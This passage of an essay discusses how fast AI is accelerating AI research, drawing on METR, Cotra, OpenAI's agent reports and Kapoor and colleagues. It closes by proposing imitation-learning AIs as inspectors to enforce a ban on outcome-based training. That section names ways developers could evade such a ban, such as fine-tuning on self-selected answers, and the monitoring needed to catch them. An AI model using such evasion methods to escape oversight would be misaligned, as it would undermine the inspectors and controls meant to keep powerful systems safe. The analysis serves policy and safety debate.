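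The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most important for predicting what happens next.

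Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose that computing power contributes growth at a rate $c$ and better methods at a rate $m$. If total progress doubles while $c$ stays the same, methods must be improving faster by a factor of

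$$\frac{2(c+m)-c}{m} = 2 + \frac{c}{m}.$$

This is 3 if the two contributions were initially equal, and 2.5 if computing power contributed half as much as methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where research labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$ are equally important, the rate of improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{LK}$. If $K$ doesn't change, finding better methods two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much, because the easiest discoveries come first and keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour, but she stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

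She compares the effect to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. She distinguishes this from giving each researcher a team of ten, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired. If she is right, speed contributes more to indirect reach than numbers do. But experiments can hold research back. In the same model, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only ten times faster if the computing power for experiments stays fixed.

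Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, because better models would help build still better ones faster. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But faster progress does not by itself make catastrophic risk high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for dramatically faster AI progress.

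OpenAI reports that before June 2026, its research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, according to the September report, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and chose which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

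OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Results varied widely by kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of training-monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

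The models in both investigations had been through outcome-based training, so neither investigation shows how much imitators would speed up AI research. Imitators might do well at fixing common faults and writing routine code, which people have documented thoroughly, and worse at long projects where they had to recover from their own mistakes. In Byrnes's view, how much they helped would affect only when a system driven by consequences was built, because human researchers would eventually build one without AI help, and any such help would bring the date forward.

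Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that current measurements show how close it is to automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which most of these measurements use, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it has the same weakness.

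Kapoor and colleagues also think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years unless regulators find a safe way to shorten them. This argument applies less to creating a superintelligence than to what happens afterwards. A new drug has to get past regulators, insurers and doctors, while an AI company can start using a better training method as soon as it works. In less than three months, OpenAI's agents went from doing less work than its research staff to doing three times as much. The rejected papers are a stronger reason for doubt. If quality superintelligence requires open-ended research, not just more training with known methods, fast and numerous agents may still lack the ability that matters most.

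### Imitators as inspectors

Fast and numerous AIs might also help prevent anyone from building a dangerous successor. In a comment on a 2023 post by Paul Christiano, a reader suggested that governments could ban advanced reinforcement learning and use a vast number of imitation learners to enforce the ban. The imitation learners would then never have to compete with systems trained on outcomes.

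The reader thought governments would accept such a ban. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons, although many could have gained from doing so. A country whose economy was already growing 25% a year thanks to imitators would have little reason to risk a war for even faster growth. Another participant was less hopeful and argued that any country that successfully broke the ban could become the world's leading economic power within ten years, so a single violation might ruin it.

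Christiano was optimistic about international cooperation in general, but he thought this plan would require the world to do somewhat better than it has with nuclear weapons. He also doubted that "no reinforcement learning" was a useful rule. A developer could obey it and still get a system that aimed at rewards, for example by having a model predict which actions would earn a high reward and then taking those actions. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor every use of AI, not only training. Christiano suggested that a limit on model size would be easier to enforce, and he preferred small models trained on an overseer's judgements to large models trained to imitate.

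One of his examples of evading the ban is fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, which uses the same training code as ordinary imitation. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to find out where the text came from and whether someone had used a checker to select it. Imitators could help by reading far more code and records than human inspectors could. The agents at OpenAI are already fairly good at monitoring training, but they look for faults that their own company wants to find, while an inspector would be looking for something that a developer wanted to hide.

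A ban would also leave developers with many idle chips. OpenAI's experience in August suggests how they might use them. In the week after the company put extra restrictions on Astra, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but more reinforcement learning on its other models made up for about 85% of the fall. If a ban covered only the most advanced models, developers would probably do more outcome-based training just below the limit. If it covered all outcome-based training, developers could use the same chips to run more imitators, including the ones that enforced the ban.
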